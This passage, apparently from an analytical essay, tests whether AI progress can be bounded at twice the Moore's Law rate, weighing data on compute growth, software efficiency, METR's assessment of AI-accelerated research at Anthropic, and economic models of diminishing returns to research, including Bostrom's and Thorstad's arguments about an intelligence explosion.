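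Percentages of the index are meaningless because its zero point is arbitrary. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, an apparent lead of 2.5 percent. Subtracting 150 from every score would preserve all the gaps, but the scores would become 16 and 12, a lead of 33 percent. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) describes a change that improves the index's uncertainty estimates, but the zero point is still arbitrary.

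The index is still useful for spotting changes in the number of points gained per year. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) noted in *The Epoch Brief* was above the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra. That is evidence of faster progress, but it doesn't establish whether progress was above or below 152 percent a year. Like Elo, the index comes from a statistical model in which a gain in points multiplies the odds of success on a test question, so steady gains in points can also be reported as exponential growth in those odds.

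A single number also depends on the mix of tests. Lee puts GPT-6 Astra at 170 on mathematics, a record at the time. On software engineering it scored 164, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Giving software more weight would reverse the two models' overall order.

### What the bound can cap

The bound could reasonably limit effective compute, researcher-equivalents or results per dollar. Effective research capacity is the best choice, since the argument for the bound is about how much research AI systems can do. The bound's defenders would also have to commit to a fixed set of research tasks, because in Li's figures, changing only the workload can take the same chips from about the bound to well above it.

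Premise 3 does not need a scale of ability. The premise is that progress would not speed up if AI took over the research, and a speed-up can be measured by comparing how long the same progress takes. If AI systems made in one year the progress that human researchers would have made in ten, progress would be ten times as fast whether people measured it in Elo points, odds or hours. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tries to estimate a speed-up of this kind at one company. Ord warns that a tenfold speed-up could be dangerous even if the shape of the growth curve never changed.

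A cap on capacity doesn't determine what the AI can do, because a thousand competent researchers may never have the idea that one brilliant researcher has. Ord calls growth in the amount of AI work a "labour explosion" and treats models of it as something of a lower bound on what might happen, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. A company could stay within the cap and still train a system that solves problems no earlier system could solve at any price.

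But capacity could also grow greatly while some abilities hardly improve. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Ord doubts that even unlimited effective compute would make today's kinds of AI excel at tasks without such a check. METR's November tests included some tasks of this kind. The AI systems designed new evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful, according to Newsroom America. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If those weaknesses persisted, a hundredfold increase in capacity might produce far more code and experiments without much improving the choice of which experiments to run.

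## Growth rates measured so far

Under Premise 2, hardware and software efficiency can each grow by a factor of up to about 1.59 a year, which gives a combined bound of 2.52. Recent data fit the hardware figure, but on the usual estimate, software efficiency alone has grown faster than the combined bound.

### Hardware

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 Forethought paper by MacAskill and Moorhouse, collects estimates for most of the factors, many of them from Epoch AI. It estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35x a year, based on the speed and price of new graphics chips. Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 to 2025, based on chip sales, was 1.49x a year. Both are below 1.59x.

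Companies have also bought far more chips, so the computing power in use has grown faster than the chips themselves have improved. The computation used in the largest training runs has risen about 4.5x a year since 2010. Developers publish few official numbers, and most of the data for the largest recent models are informal estimates by outsiders. For 2022 to 2024, the 90 percent interval for annual growth runs from 1.5x, within the Moore's Law range, to 11.8x.

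The combined computing power of the Nvidia AI chips in use has grown about 2.3x a year since 2019. That figure excludes other chips, such as Google's. Li's similar estimate of 2.6x is for growth in raw capacity over a single year.

### Software efficiency

The standard estimate, based on comparing language models of different ages, is that training a model to a given level of performance takes a third as much computation each year as it did the year before. A threefold gain each year is a doubling every seven and a half months, nearly two and a half times as fast as premise 2 allows. Compilers gained only 4 to 7 percent a year in the late twentieth century, so progress in older software did not predict progress in AI well.

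Developers also improve a model after its main training, for example by teaching it to use tools or by having it produce many answers and pick the best. Anthropic informally estimates that these post-training enhancements add another 3x a year. Nearly all the enhancements that researchers have studied date from 2022 and 2023, so little history supports that estimate.

Even without post-training enhancements, training efficiency grows 3x a year and computing power per dollar grows 1.35x. Together they make about 4x a year, a doubling every six months, which exceeds the bound. With Epoch AI's higher hardware figure, the product is about 4.5x. At the current pace of chip improvement, the bound would hold only if software efficiency grew no more than about 1.7x to 1.9x a year.

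### The price of a fixed result

The cost of achieving a fixed benchmark score has fallen much faster still. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that it falls about 13-fold a year. In one case, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science questions fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months, a rate of more than 80-fold a year.

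MacAskill and Moorhouse give a similar example. In late 2022, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). By early 2025, a model that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, cost about $0.04. They estimate that the price fell roughly tenfold a year.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Range | How measured | Against 2.52x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
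| Computing power per dollar | 1.35x to 1.49x | 1.36x to 1.66x for the higher figure | Chip performance divided by price | Below |
| Total AI computing power | 2.3x to 2.6x | Not given | Chips installed or sold | About equal, including higher spending |
| Computation in the largest training runs | 4.5x | 1.5x to 11.8x for 2022–2024 | Company figures and informal estimates | Above, including higher spending |
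| Training efficiency | 3x | Not given | Computation needed for equal performance | Above |
| Training efficiency × computing power per dollar | 4x to 4.5x | Not given | Product of the two estimates | Above |
| Results per dollar at a fixed benchmark score | 13x | 3x to 1,000x, depending on test and score | Price of running a model that reaches the score | Above |

### Why the efficiency estimates differ so much

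Much of the spread comes from the choice of test and score. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of what it costs to run language models, lists earlier estimates that range from 3.23-fold a year on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, to 24.5-fold on MATH 500, an easier set of problems. Another estimate it lists ranges from 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. *How much does it cost to think?* (2026), a personal blog post, reports a narrower range from a team at MIT, 5-fold to 10-fold.

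The measured rate also depends on the starting date. The first model to reach a given score is often large, inefficient and expensive, because it has no competitors at that level. Smaller competitors soon follow, so a study that covers only this period finds a very steep fall in price. A study that tracks the same score for longer finds a lower average rate, because it includes later years when the price fell more slowly.

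More fundamentally, training efficiency and running cost are separate quantities. A benchmark price covers only the cost of running a finished model, so a developer can lower it by spending more on training. For example, a company can train a small model for much longer than usual until it matches a larger one, which raises the training bill once but makes every later answer cheaper.

MacAskill and Moorhouse cite two rules for converting between gains in training efficiency and gains in running efficiency, and the two give different results. In experiments with a simple board game, ten times as much computation in training let a program use about a fifteenth as much when playing. The effect appears smaller for language models. Their developers get the best results from a fixed amount of training computation by scaling the size of the model and the amount of data equally, so a model a third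 the size, trained on a third of the data, takes a ninth as much computation to train and a third as much to run. By that rule, a threefold fall in the computation needed to run a model requires a ninefold gain in training efficiency.

By these rules, the threefold yearly gain in training efficiency should cut running costs by a factor of 1.7 to 3.6. Cheaper chips raise that factor to between 2.3 and 5.4, a range that includes the bound but is well below Epoch AI's estimate of 13. Adding the 4.5x growth in training computation raises it to between 5 and 32, which includes Epoch AI's estimate. So larger training budgets could account for much of the fall in prices, and the 13-fold figure overstates how quickly the technology itself improves.

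Competition could explain part of the fall in prices, but not all of it, because models of a given capability have also come to fit on smaller machines. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reported that the best freely downloadable models that fit on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models of any kind. But these comparisons rely on benchmarks, and developers of small models may tune their models to do well on well-known tests.

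### Growth that money buys

Better chips explain only a small part of the growth in training computation. Growth of 4.5x a year is about 2.2 doublings, and improvements in computing power per dollar account for 0.4 to 0.6 of them. The rest comes from developers buying or renting more chips and using them for longer, which requires spending to at least triple each year.

Company accounts show growth of about this size. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x, according to a data insight by Josh You on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

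This can't continue for long. If Anthropic's spending quadrupled every year from an annual rate of $40 billion, it would reach $640 billion in two years and about $160 trillion in six, more than the current annual output of the world economy. Growth could also reach physical limits at around the same time. In early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse thought the largest training runs could grow another 10,000-fold before power supplies and other constraints stopped further growth, which would take about six years at 4.5x a year.

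In the meantime, spending growth can even speed up. Todd (2026) found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8x in the first part of 2026. More revenue means more money for chips. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic needed to speed up for this to happen. OpenAI had been growing 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic about 10x, so the combined growth rate rose as Anthropic's share of the total increased. Total revenue would keep accelerating only until Anthropic dominated it, and would then grow at whatever rate Anthropic could sustain.

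Without the growth in spending, which the bound leaves out, about 4x a year remains. A defender of the bound can reply that the remaining 4x also cost money, because researchers find efficient algorithms by running experiments, and both the number of researchers and the computing power for their experiments grew quickly over the period. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that this growth kept progress steady while each improvement became harder to find. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment of Anthropic that the post discusses.

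If research budgets had stayed flat, efficiency would probably have grown more slowly than 3x a year, perhaps slowly enough to fit premise 2, but nobody has tested this at a leading company. The measured rates therefore refute premise 2 for recent AI development, when budgets rose sharply, but it may still hold for a developer that can no longer raise its spending.

### MacAskill and Moorhouse's projection

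MacAskill and Moorhouse use these rates to project "AI research effort", the number of human researchers working remotely who could contribute as much as all AI systems together. This is the AI part of effective research capacity, but for the whole world instead of one laboratory.

They first estimate how fast the number of AI workers of a fixed ability could grow. Running a model of a given ability gets about 10x cheaper each year, and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5x, so the number of AI workers could grow 25x a year. Post-training enhancements would raise this to 75x, and using cleverer models instead of more of them could raise it further. The number of human researchers, adjusted for productivity, grows by at most 4 percent a year.

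The paper has two scenarios for the decade after AI research effort draws level with human research effort.

| Component | Current growth per year | Conservative case | Aggressive case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 4.5x | None | 2x |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3x | 2.5x | 5x |
| Inference compute | 2.5x | 2x | 2.5x |
| AI research effort | At least 25x | 5x | 25x |
| Total growth over the decade | | About 10 million-fold | About 100 trillion-fold |

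The conservative case assumes that power shortages have already stopped training runs from growing, that AI researchers do not set off a feedback loop in software, and that efficiency and inference compute grow about 30 percent more slowly than now. Over ten years, efficiency then improves 10,000-fold and inference compute grows 1,000-fold. Multiplied together, these give a 10-million-fold increase, or 5x a year, which is about a thousand times the growth the bound allows over the decade.

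Part of that growth again comes from spending, because chips improve too slowly to double the available computing power every year. For a fixed budget, the conservative case implies growth of 3.4x to 3.7x a year, which is still above the bound.

The efficiency figure is the weakest part of this scenario. MacAskill and Moorhouse tie efficiency gains to growth in training computation in a separate projection for the coming decade. At current rates, efficiency rises 5.4-fold for each tenfold increase in computation, so a 10,000-fold increase brings a gain of about 835-fold, which they round up to 1,000. In the conservative case, training computation does not grow at all, yet efficiency gains are ten times as large. AI systems doing as much research as all human researchers might find improvements without larger training runs, but that comes close to the feedback loop that the scenario rules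 out.

Even with lower figures for efficiency growth, AI research effort still tends to grow faster than the bound. With inference compute doubling every year, efficiency growth of only 2x a year would make research effort grow 4x a year, or a millionfold over the decade. Efficiency growth would have to fall to about 1.26x a year for the total to stay within the bound.

The projection also assumes that research effort rises in step with the number of AI researchers, which the paper accepts is debatable. A million identical AI researchers may duplicate one another's work or wait for the same experiments. However, the paper's main conclusion, that AI could bring a century of technological progress within a decade, doesn't depend on breaking the bound. The paper calculates that that much progress would require research effort to roughly double every year.

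Fast growth in AI research effort can also stay hidden for years because it starts from a small base. Suppose that a laboratory has 1,000 human researchers and AI systems that do the work of 10 more, and that the AI contribution grows 5x a year. Total capacity grows by 4 percent in the first year, 19 percent in the second, 80 percent in the third and 222 percent in the fourth. Someone who measured total capacity for the first three years would conclude that growth was within the bound, even though the AI contribution had been growing faster than the bound from the start.

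### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Until recently, there was only theory to go on for premise 3, that handing research over to AI does not speed it up. The first detailed evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed some fifteen employees and studied internal records of test scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the team did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a full account of the findings.

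METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines internal and external tests. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers brought the estimate down to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

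*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With only the public models, one could still argue that Anthropic had made a single leap with Claude Mythos, a large model it first announced in April 2026, and had otherwise kept to its old pace.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps about 80 percent. The team was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. AI systems could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on their own. They helped human researchers, who still directed the work.

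Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic was allowed to remove non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, which would test premise 2 most directly, and details of the bottlenecks that might slow further progress. METR admits that readers have to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. It took no payment from Anthropic, but it noted that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies.

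A comparison with Anthropic's public statements suggests that METR did not exaggerate. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

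METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Under Anthropic's safety policy, as Cotra summarises it, progress counts as dramatically accelerated if it is twice as fast as the best sustained pace from before AI contributed much, or the company expects it to be, and AI is a plausible cause. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

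### Twice AI's earlier pace

METR found that Anthropic's recent progress was about twice as fast as its earlier progress, which was already much faster than Moore's Law. Scores that used to rise by about 15 points a year now rise by about 29. This doubling is unrelated to the factor of two in the doubled Moore's Law bound.

Translating those points into effective compute requires the strong assumption that each point represents the same number of doublings at every level. If so, and effective compute was growing about tenfold a year before the acceleration, then 1.9 times as many doublings a year makes it grow almost eightyfold. The lowest of METR's alternative estimates, 1.1, gives nearly 13-fold growth. Those totals include the effect of rising spending, but METR found no acceleration in training computation, so the extra growth must come from software.

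Cotra estimates that software efficiency would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before to double the overall pace of progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse's rates lead to a similar answer. Before the acceleration, training computation doubled 2.2 times a year and software efficiency, counting post-training enhancements, doubled 3.2 times, for a total of 5.3 after rounding. Doubling the overall pace would take 10.7 doublings a year. If training computation still doubles only 2.2 times a year, software efficiency has to double 8.5 times, or about every six weeks, which is 2.7 times as often as before. This result depends on Anthropic's informal figure for post-training and on how the index converts into effective compute, so it is better evidence of roughly how far above the bound AI may be than of any exact rate.

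The research labour behind that speed-up would have grown by much more. Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so labour has to increase fourfold to double the rate of discovery. On this basis, doubling the overall pace takes roughly 4 to 9 times as much labour at first, and more once researchers have used up the easier ideas. Cotra's rough estimate for today is 10 times as much labour, as if each researcher did ten days' work every day. Anthropic's staff informally report 12 times.

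A figure of 10 would be evidence against the bound as a limit on research capacity, since Anthropic's capacity would have grown tenfold in a short time, mostly because of AI. It would also show how much of a large increase in labour can fail to improve the models. But Cotra derived the estimate from METR's result, so it can't confirm that result. People are also often poor judges of how much a tool speeds up their own work.

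### What one year of acceleration can show

METR's finding is evidence against premise 3, because it suggests that AI is already speeding up research while people still direct it. The finding is weaker evidence about what happens next, since the same year of scores could reflect a one-time jump, a lasting increase in pace, or a pace that is still increasing.

The estimate depends heavily on when the acceleration supposedly began. *Over eight months of progress in two* discusses Anthropic's scores up to the first Mythos model. If the faster period starts with Claude Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it starts one model later, with Opus 4.6, the pace rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of more than 4. The second estimate relies almost entirely on two months of progress and one exceptional model.

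METR had more models, including unreleased ones, and ruled out a one-time jump as the sole explanation. But dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump combined with a smaller increase in pace also fits well. Allowing for a jump at the first Mythos model leaves a pace 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times if the faster trend starts ten weeks later. In dprkay's view, the speed-up was about 1.5 times for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. The pace would then still be increasing, which would be more worrying than a steady 1.9.

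Progress has also accelerated before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an earlier speed-up in three of four measures of capability, apparently because developers had begun building reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Some of the recent acceleration at Anthropic could have a similar source. dprkay notes that one researcher quoted in METR's assessment preferred an explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic had redacted that explanation. Two of the eleven researchers quoted mentioned hiring as a major factor.

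Even the part of the speed-up that AI did cause may depend on spending. dprkay points out that the daily cost of the AI used by a heavy user among OpenAI's researchers doubled between 10 July and 15 August 2026, to about $7,500. If a company has to keep doubling that bill to keep its research accelerating, budgets will limit the speed-up within a few years, just as they will limit the growth of training runs.

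Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra warns that simply extending a compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. Another year of scores would show much more clearly whether the pace is still accelerating. Anthropic's models will gain about 29 points between October 2026 and October 2027 if the pace has doubled once and settled, or nearly 60 if it doubles again.

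## Diminishing returns to research effort

Premise 4 states that AI improves no faster than effective research capacity grows. Whether it does depends on how much progress each extra unit of research brings, which economists have studied in other fields for decades. Their usual equation is:

dA/dt = d × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, such as software efficiency or the number of transistors on a chip. R is effective research capacity, and d is a constant that depends on the units.

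The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually assume a lower value, because researchers duplicate some of one another's work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses 0.75 for the economy as a whole, so a hundredfold increase in researchers speeds up progress only about 30-fold. The value for AI might be closer to 1, because copies of an AI system are all equally able. When a human field expands, it has to hire less able people, which may account for about half of the apparent diminishing returns from adding researchers.

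The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When λ is 1, each doubling of the technology takes 2^β times as much research as the last. If β is 0, every doubling takes the same amount of research. If β is 1, each takes twice as much as the last, and if β is 3, eight times as much.

Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of technology, d × R^λ × A^(−β). This rate stays constant only if R^λ and A^β grow equally fast. So if capacity grows at a steady rate g, technology settles at:

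growth rate of technology = (λ/β) × g

If technology grows faster than this, the difficulty of finding ideas rises faster than research capacity, and progress slows down. If technology grows more slowly, progress speeds up.

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) defines r as the number of times output doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The formula uses continuously compounded rates, so if capacity grows 2.52x a year, technology grows by a factor of 2.52^r a year.

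| Returns to research (r) | Doubling time of technology | Yearly growth of technology |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 22.5 months | 45% |
| 0.5 | 18 months | 59% |
| 1 | 9 months | 152% |
| 1.2 | 7.5 months | 203% |

Capacity growth is therefore a ceiling on progress only if r is at most 1. Premise 2 requires an even lower r, because it allows software efficiency to double only every 18 months. If capacity doubles every nine months and all of it goes into software, r has to be 0.5 or less.

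Technology takes time to settle at these rates. With λ at 0.75 and capacity doubling every nine months, the gap between technology's current doubling time and its final one halves each year. Suppose r is 1.2 and technology initially doubles every 24 months. The doubling time falls to about 16 months after one year and 12 months after two, and it takes about three and a half years to drop below nine months. So in a short takeoff, premise 4 could hold even if r is above 1.

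### Moore's Law and the number of researchers

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from the chip industry. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 makers of chip equipment. They divided the total by the wages of highly educated workers to find how many researchers the money could have hired. By this measure, the industry needed 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971 to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years.

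These data are the standard illustration of diminishing returns, but they also show high returns. Over 43 years, chip density doubled about 21.5 times, a roughly three-million-fold increase. Research effort grew 18-fold, which is only about 4.2 doublings. Density therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, so r was about 5. Bloom and colleagues put β at 0.2, which means each doubling of density took only about 15 percent more research than the one before.

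Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, commenting on an earlier draft that put the increase in researchers at 25-fold, found the increase unsurprising. By then, chips were already 32 million times as dense as in 1970, and the industry was doubling that density. In absolute terms, each researcher was adding more than a million times as much density as a researcher had in 1970.

If research on AI had returns this high, capacity growing at the doubled Moore's Law rate would make AI improve about 100-fold a year. But chips are an extreme case. The study's estimates for other fields imply much lower returns:

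| What improved | β | r | Yearly growth if research effort grew 2.52x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 0.2 | 5 | about 10,000% |
| Sales of individual companies | 1.1 | 0.9 | 132% |
| Productivity of the US economy | 3.4 | 0.3 | 31% |
| Corn yields (two estimates) | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.14 to 0.22 | 14% to 23% |

Premise 4 holds easily for corn and for the economy as a whole, barely holds for company sales, and fails for chips. For AI software, Forethought estimates that r is around 1, close to the point where the premise fails.

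The value of 5 for chips is uncertain, partly because it depends on whose research counts. If each firm's spending counts only in proportion to its share of semiconductor patents, research effort rose as little as eightfold, and r was about 7. Counting only Intel and AMD gives a 352-fold rise and an r of about 2.5. But Intel did 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971, so the later growth in its research greatly overstates the industry's. All these estimates of r are well above 1.

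A bigger problem is that the spending figures leave out research in other fields, such as materials science, that also helped chip engineers. This doesn't threaten the study's main conclusion, because outside help makes chip research look more productive, and its measured productivity fell anyway. But if the outside research grew faster than the industry's own, the total effort behind Moore's Law rose more than 18-fold, and r was below 5.

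The spending on chip research also paid for laboratories and equipment, so AI systems that doubled only the thinking would not double all the inputs. Forethought assumes that thinking makes up 60 percent of the inputs, which lowers r from about 5 to about 3. It expects r to fall further as engineers use up the easier improvements.

The estimate of r also depends on the unit of progress. Halving the width of a transistor lets four times as many fit on a chip, so if engineers measured progress by width instead of density, r would be half as large. Uncertainty about λ, however, hardly affects the estimate. When Bloom and colleagues assumed a λ of 0.75 instead of 1, their estimate of how fast research productivity fell shrank by a quarter. This lowers β by a quarter too, so r stays at about 5.

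### Harder ideas, more researchers

Thorstad uses the chip study as evidence against the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. This hypothesis usually involves a growth rate that keeps rising. A bound of twice the Moore's Law rate already rules that out, but diminishing returns would slow exponential growth too.

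One of Thorstad's objections is that discoveries get harder to make as a field advances. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the first fish are easy to catch but the ones that remain are warier and live in deeper water. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same problem, because the remaining discoveries are harder to make no matter who does the research.

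In terms of the research equation, Thorstad argues that AI would not lower β. This is plausible, but AI could still make research effort, R, grow much faster than the roughly 4 percent a year it has averaged in the United States since 1930.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate how much more research it would take to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. They assume that λ is 0.75 and β is 2.4 for the whole economy, so r is only about 0.31. Increasing research by 4 percent a year then raises productivity by 1.25 percent a year, and fitting a century of progress into a decade requires productivity to grow ten times as fast.

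Because researchers duplicate one another's work, making progress ten times as fast requires an immediate increase in research effort by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. Ideas then get harder to find ten times as quickly, so maintaining the pace requires effort to grow 40 percent a year instead of 4, or about 29-fold over ten years. The total increase is about 600-fold (21.5 × 29). Without the initial jump, effort has to double roughly every year, or grow about a thousandfold over the decade.

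The doubled Moore's Law bound allows research effort to grow ten-thousandfold in ten years. Even if r is as low as 0.31, that growth could produce more than a century of progress in a decade. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, research effort grows ten-million-fold and produces more than three hundred years of progress in the decade.

Low returns still matter to a forecast of AI progress. At an r of 0.31, technology eventually grows about 33 percent a year, which is fast compared with the wider economy but far slower than the growth of the research behind it.

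### Bottlenecks and physical limits

The 600-fold calculation assumes that AI can replace human researchers at every kind of work, including experiments. Thorstad objects that a single bottleneck can hold back the whole process. By Amdahl's law, speeding up nine tenths of an algorithm makes it at most ten times as fast. Hardware has many potential bottlenecks, including mining the materials, building the factories and generating the power.

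MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average across fields, so the slowest field doesn't determine it. Mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even if drug trials took as long as ever. With so much thinking available, researchers could also design experiments far more carefully, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations.

They also give a less favourable version of their model, based on a suggestion by the economist Phil Trammell, in which AI researchers first do the tasks that many can work on at once, until almost everything left has to wait for experiments that run one after another. The rate of progress then rises only with the logarithm of research effort. A ten-million-fold increase in effort raises productivity growth from 1.5 percent a year to 19.6 percent, even without allowing for ideas getting harder to find. If effort grew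 at the doubled Moore's Law rate, productivity growth would reach about 12 percent after ten years, and the decade would bring roughly 45 years of progress instead of a century.

Most experiments in AI research are computer programs, and better algorithms reduce the computing power they need. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that this could gradually loosen the bottleneck. Even Thorstad's example allows a large speed-up. If software efficiency doubled every 18 months and research became ten times as fast, efficiency would double in less than two months. Bottlenecks would have to be much tighter than in that example to keep AI's rate of improvement within twice the Moore's Law rate.

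Thorstad also expects growth to run into physical limits, noting that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Such limits affect how far growth can go more than how fast it can be before reaching them. Forethought also assumes that software has 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains left.

### Who has to provide the evidence

Thorstad argues that these obstacles put the burden of proof on anyone who expects growth to keep accelerating over many orders of magnitude, because extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. The philosopher David Chalmers, for example, argues that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent machines. As evidence, he cites Alan Turing, whose greater ability as a designer let him design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example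 from the start of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries.

That is a good reason not to assume that high returns will last, including the chip industry's r of 5. But it doesn't establish that r is at most 1 today, which defenders of premise 4 need to show. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a review of recent criticism by philosophers, judges the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable but finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could change AI systems' abilities quickly enough to matter for safety.

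### Bostrom's recalcitrance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the same problem with a simpler equation in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of effort, adjusted for quality, that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for each unit of improvement. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, one step in his argument is that recalcitrance will not grow much before AI becomes superintelligent.

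Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, considers an AI whose contribution to its own improvement is proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is at most linear, and there is no explosion. In the research equation with λ = 1, these two cases correspond to β = 1 and β = 2, respectively.

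Benthall expects recalcitrance to rise as an AI improves its own ability to predict. Perfect accuracy and the speed of the hardware limit how well any program can calculate, so an AI eventually needs better machines and more data to keep improving. This is a bigger problem for an AI that can only rewrite its own code than for the growth that the bound describes, which includes better hardware.

Bostrom considers a much more explosive case, in which recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that doubling intelligence halves the effort needed for each further unit. This corresponds to a β of 0. He justifies this case by supposing that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months with roughly constant human effort to improve it, which he considers roughly in line with Moore's Law and software advances.

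Progress accelerates sharply once the AI contributes as much as all the people working on it and its contribution grows with its intelligence. In Thorstad's account of the model, the first doubling of intelligence takes seven and a half months. Intelligence passes a thousand times its starting level just before the end of month 18 and becomes infinite at 18 months.

Thorstad argues that Bostrom gets the history wrong. The chip industry's research effort rose 18-fold rather than staying constant, and computers did not become twice as intelligent each time their hardware doubled. Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance has been rising and that, on Bostrom's own model, intelligence would not even grow exponentially.

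The point about research effort is correct but makes little difference by itself. Recalcitrance is the effort per unit of improvement, not per doubling. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as much effort in 2014 as in 1971, but it added about three million times as many transistors. Recalcitrance per transistor therefore fell about 165,000-fold. Changing β from 0 to 0.2 to match the chip data only delays the point at which Bostrom's model reaches infinity from 18 months to about 23 months.

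Thorstad's conclusion therefore depends on the claim that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware. The evidence is that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in Go ratings, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, as it has in chess. If each doubling of hardware adds the same number of points to intelligence, computers gained intelligence at a constant rate while research effort rose 18-fold, so recalcitrance also rose 18-fold.

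The right scale depends on what the AI contributes to research. Bostrom's scale suits research capacity, since twice as much hardware can run twice as many copies of an AI. Thorstad's scale better suits problems that only a more intelligent researcher could solve.

The date at which intelligence would become infinite is not a realistic forecast. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that even growth towards infinity is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest.

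The model still shows how much depends on β. If λ is 1, an r of about 1 for AI software implies a β of about 1. With that β, intelligence in Bostrom's model never becomes infinite, and its growth settles at the Moore's Law rate of one doubling every 18 months.

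## Whether feedback can raise the growth rate

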